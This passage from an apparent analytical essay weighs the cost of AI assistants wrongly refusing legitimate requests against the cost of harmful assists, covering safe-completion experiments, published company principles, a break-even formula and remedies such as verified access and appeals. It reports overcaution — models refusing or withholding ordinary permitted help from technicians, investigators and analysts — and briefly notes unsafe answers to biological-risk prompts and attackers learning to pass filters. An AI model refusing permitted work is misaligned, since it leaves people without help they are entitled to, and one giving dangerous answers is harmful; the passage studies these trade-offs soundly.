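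Most of the gain in helpfulness therefore came on prompts the researchers had classed as malicious. They acknowledge that their automated classifier was cautious and sometimes applied that label to arguably ambiguous prompts, so some of those users may have had legitimate reasons to ask. But the experiment gives less reason than the overall scores suggest to expect a large reduction in the harm from wrongful refusals. The helpfulness scores also leave out unsafe responses, so a model that either answers dangerously or refuses is scored only on its refusals and will score badly, even if users found its dangerous answers very useful.

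Human reviewers also preferred safe completion. Three to five of them compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. GPT-5 was more helpful than o3 in 56% of cases and less helpful in 32%, but those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

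When safe-completion models gave unsafe answers, those answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This lowers the cost of a harmful assist in the cost formula, so a provider can adopt a more lenient policy.

For some legitimate users, safe completion still amounts to a refusal. GPT-5 withheld the electrical details for the fireworks question and instead listed standards to follow and questions for suppliers, which a licensed technician probably knows already. Hugging Face's investigators needed to understand specific commands, so general advice about responding to a break-in wouldn't have helped them either. The reviewers hadn't written the prompts and had no task that depended on the response, which makes it easier to appreciate a thoughtful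 alternative. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question at least made clear what it left out, unlike the vague answers that people liked in experiments on partial compliance.

### What the companies' rules say about refusing

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published principles that count an unnecessary refusal as a failure. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A wrongful refusal fails on faithfulness, but OpenAI still sets firm boundaries that users can't override, and it doesn't assign numerical weights to the values.

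Explaining an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that it didn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Under this policy, a model shouldn't decline a permitted request just because it seems distasteful. That would rule out many of the moralizing refusals that Chatbot Arena's visitors voted against.

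In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that unhelpfulness has real downsides and is never automatically safe. It wants Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message, then choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Some information is so dangerous that Claude should withhold it even if only one sender in a million would misuse it. Other requests are worth answering even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer would do little harm.

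This reasoning resembles the cost formula applied to one request at a time. If p is the share of senders who mean harm, refusing everyone is better when:

p × cost of a harmful assist > (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful refusal

When 1% of senders mean harm, refusing everyone is better than helping everyone if one harmful assist does more harm than 99 wrongful refusals. When one sender in a million means harm, it has to do more harm than about a million wrongful refusals. The threshold of 99 is higher than the 39.6 in the first example because that example compared two imperfect policies, while this one compares helping everyone with helping nobody.

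Neither company's principles settle what the cost of a wrongful refusal should include. One could read faithfulness to users, or choosing the best response for everyone who might ask, as applying only to the current request. But if a refusal today leads a doctor to avoid the assistant in an emergency next year, that loss is as real as today's inconvenience. Counting such later losses would favour answering more often when legitimate users have a lot at stake and the possible harm is limited.

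### Measures that reduce the conflict

Verified access is the most promising way to help people whose work resembles an attacker's. Anthropic now offers the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.2, which organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI similarly planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first, then widen access for defenders.

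A provider can compare a verified-access programme with loosening its filters for everyone. Suppose 30% of policy A's wrongful refusals affect people who qualify for verified access and sign up. The programme prevents 14,850 wrongful refusals. If criminals with stolen or fraudulent accounts get help with 50 more harmful requests, the provider avoids 297 wrongful refusals for each extra harmful request it helps with. Loosening the filters for everyone by switching to policy B avoids only 39.6. The programme's advantage would shrink if criminals with verified accounts could do much more damage, and people without verified access would still face the ordinary filter.

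An appeals process could help users who are wrongly refused. Under policy A, the assistant refuses 57,500 requests in total, of which 86% are legitimate. If a tenth of the refused users appealed and each review took five minutes, reviewers would need about 480 hours for every million borderline requests. A large company could afford this, but a decision the next morning would be too late for someone in an emergency. An automated review could be immediate, though attackers would quickly learn what to write to pass it. Slower appeals would still help providers find patterns of wrongful refusals and show users that the company was willing to correct them.

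Telling refused users about a fix costs much less and doesn't help attackers unless it also reveals how to get around the filter. Suppose someone who leaves loses 2 units of value a week and would stay away for 50 weeks, losing 100 in total. If a message brings them back after five weeks, they lose only 10. With a 5% chance of leaving, the average loss from a wrongful refusal falls from 6 to 1.5, and the break-even falls from 237.6 to 59.4. A provider that can win people back quickly can therefore justify stricter filters than one whose users never learn about its improvements.

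Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) presented the new Fable as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. An analyst whose malware log Fable 5 had blocked would want to know whether Fable 5.1 accepts such logs. If the new filter still blocks them, sending the analyst the announcement would only lead to a second refusal.
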